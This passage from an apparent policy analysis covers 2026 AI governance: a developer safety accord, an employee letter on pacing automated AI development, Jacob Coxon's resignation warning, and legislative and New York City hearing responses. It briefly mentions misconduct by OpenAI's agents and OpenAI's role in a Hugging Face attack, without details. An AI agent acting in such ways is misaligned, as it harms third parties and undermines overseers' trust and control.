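Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that a pledge covering most of the leading American developers is the kind most likely to weaken demand for a law. So far there is little sign of this. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, and members of Congress have kept proposing bills. If a legislator cited the accord as a reason to vote against one of these bills, that would be better evidence that it had displaced regulation.

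### What the July letter achieved

Employees have also sought outside oversight by speaking publicly. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They argued that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone.

Amodei and chief scientists at several developers signed the letter, so it was not a revolt against management. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was much less risky for an employee than accusing a manager of skipping a test, but nearly a quarter of the signatories on the first day still withheld their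 names.

Executives took up the idea of pacing in September, and Amodei borrowed the phrase for the title of his essay. The letter may have helped by showing how many employees agreed, but Amodei had signed it himself, so it is hard to know who influenced whom. In his essay, he gives two other reasons for changing his mind, AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had disclosed its role in that attack a week before the letter appeared.

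### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's warning of 8 September had a more visible effect on politicians. After leaving Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked on safety at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, with proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a pause in advanced AI (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

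Many of them were responding directly to Coxon, and Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the reaction as broader than after earlier warnings from AI company employees. But some of the legislation was already under way. Senator Ted Cruz mentioned a bill on catastrophic risks that he was preparing with two colleagues. One of them, John Thune, had already told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements the day after Coxon's post, and its own agents' misconduct gave it ample reason to do so.

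Republican leaders in the House gave no sign of urgency, and the chamber had only four more working days before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the people who made them. Coxon had offered an opinion about where the industry was heading, and legislators could accept or reject it without investigating. By contrast, the researchers who found the German wiki posts gave Blumenthal specific facts to ask OpenAI about, and his letter of 9 September did not mention Coxon.

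The clearest official result came from New York City, where City Council Speaker Julie Menin invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied to its requests. Menin was also sponsoring a bill to give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports. That would do more for an employee deciding whether to speak than another public warning, because it would offset part of what they stand to lose.
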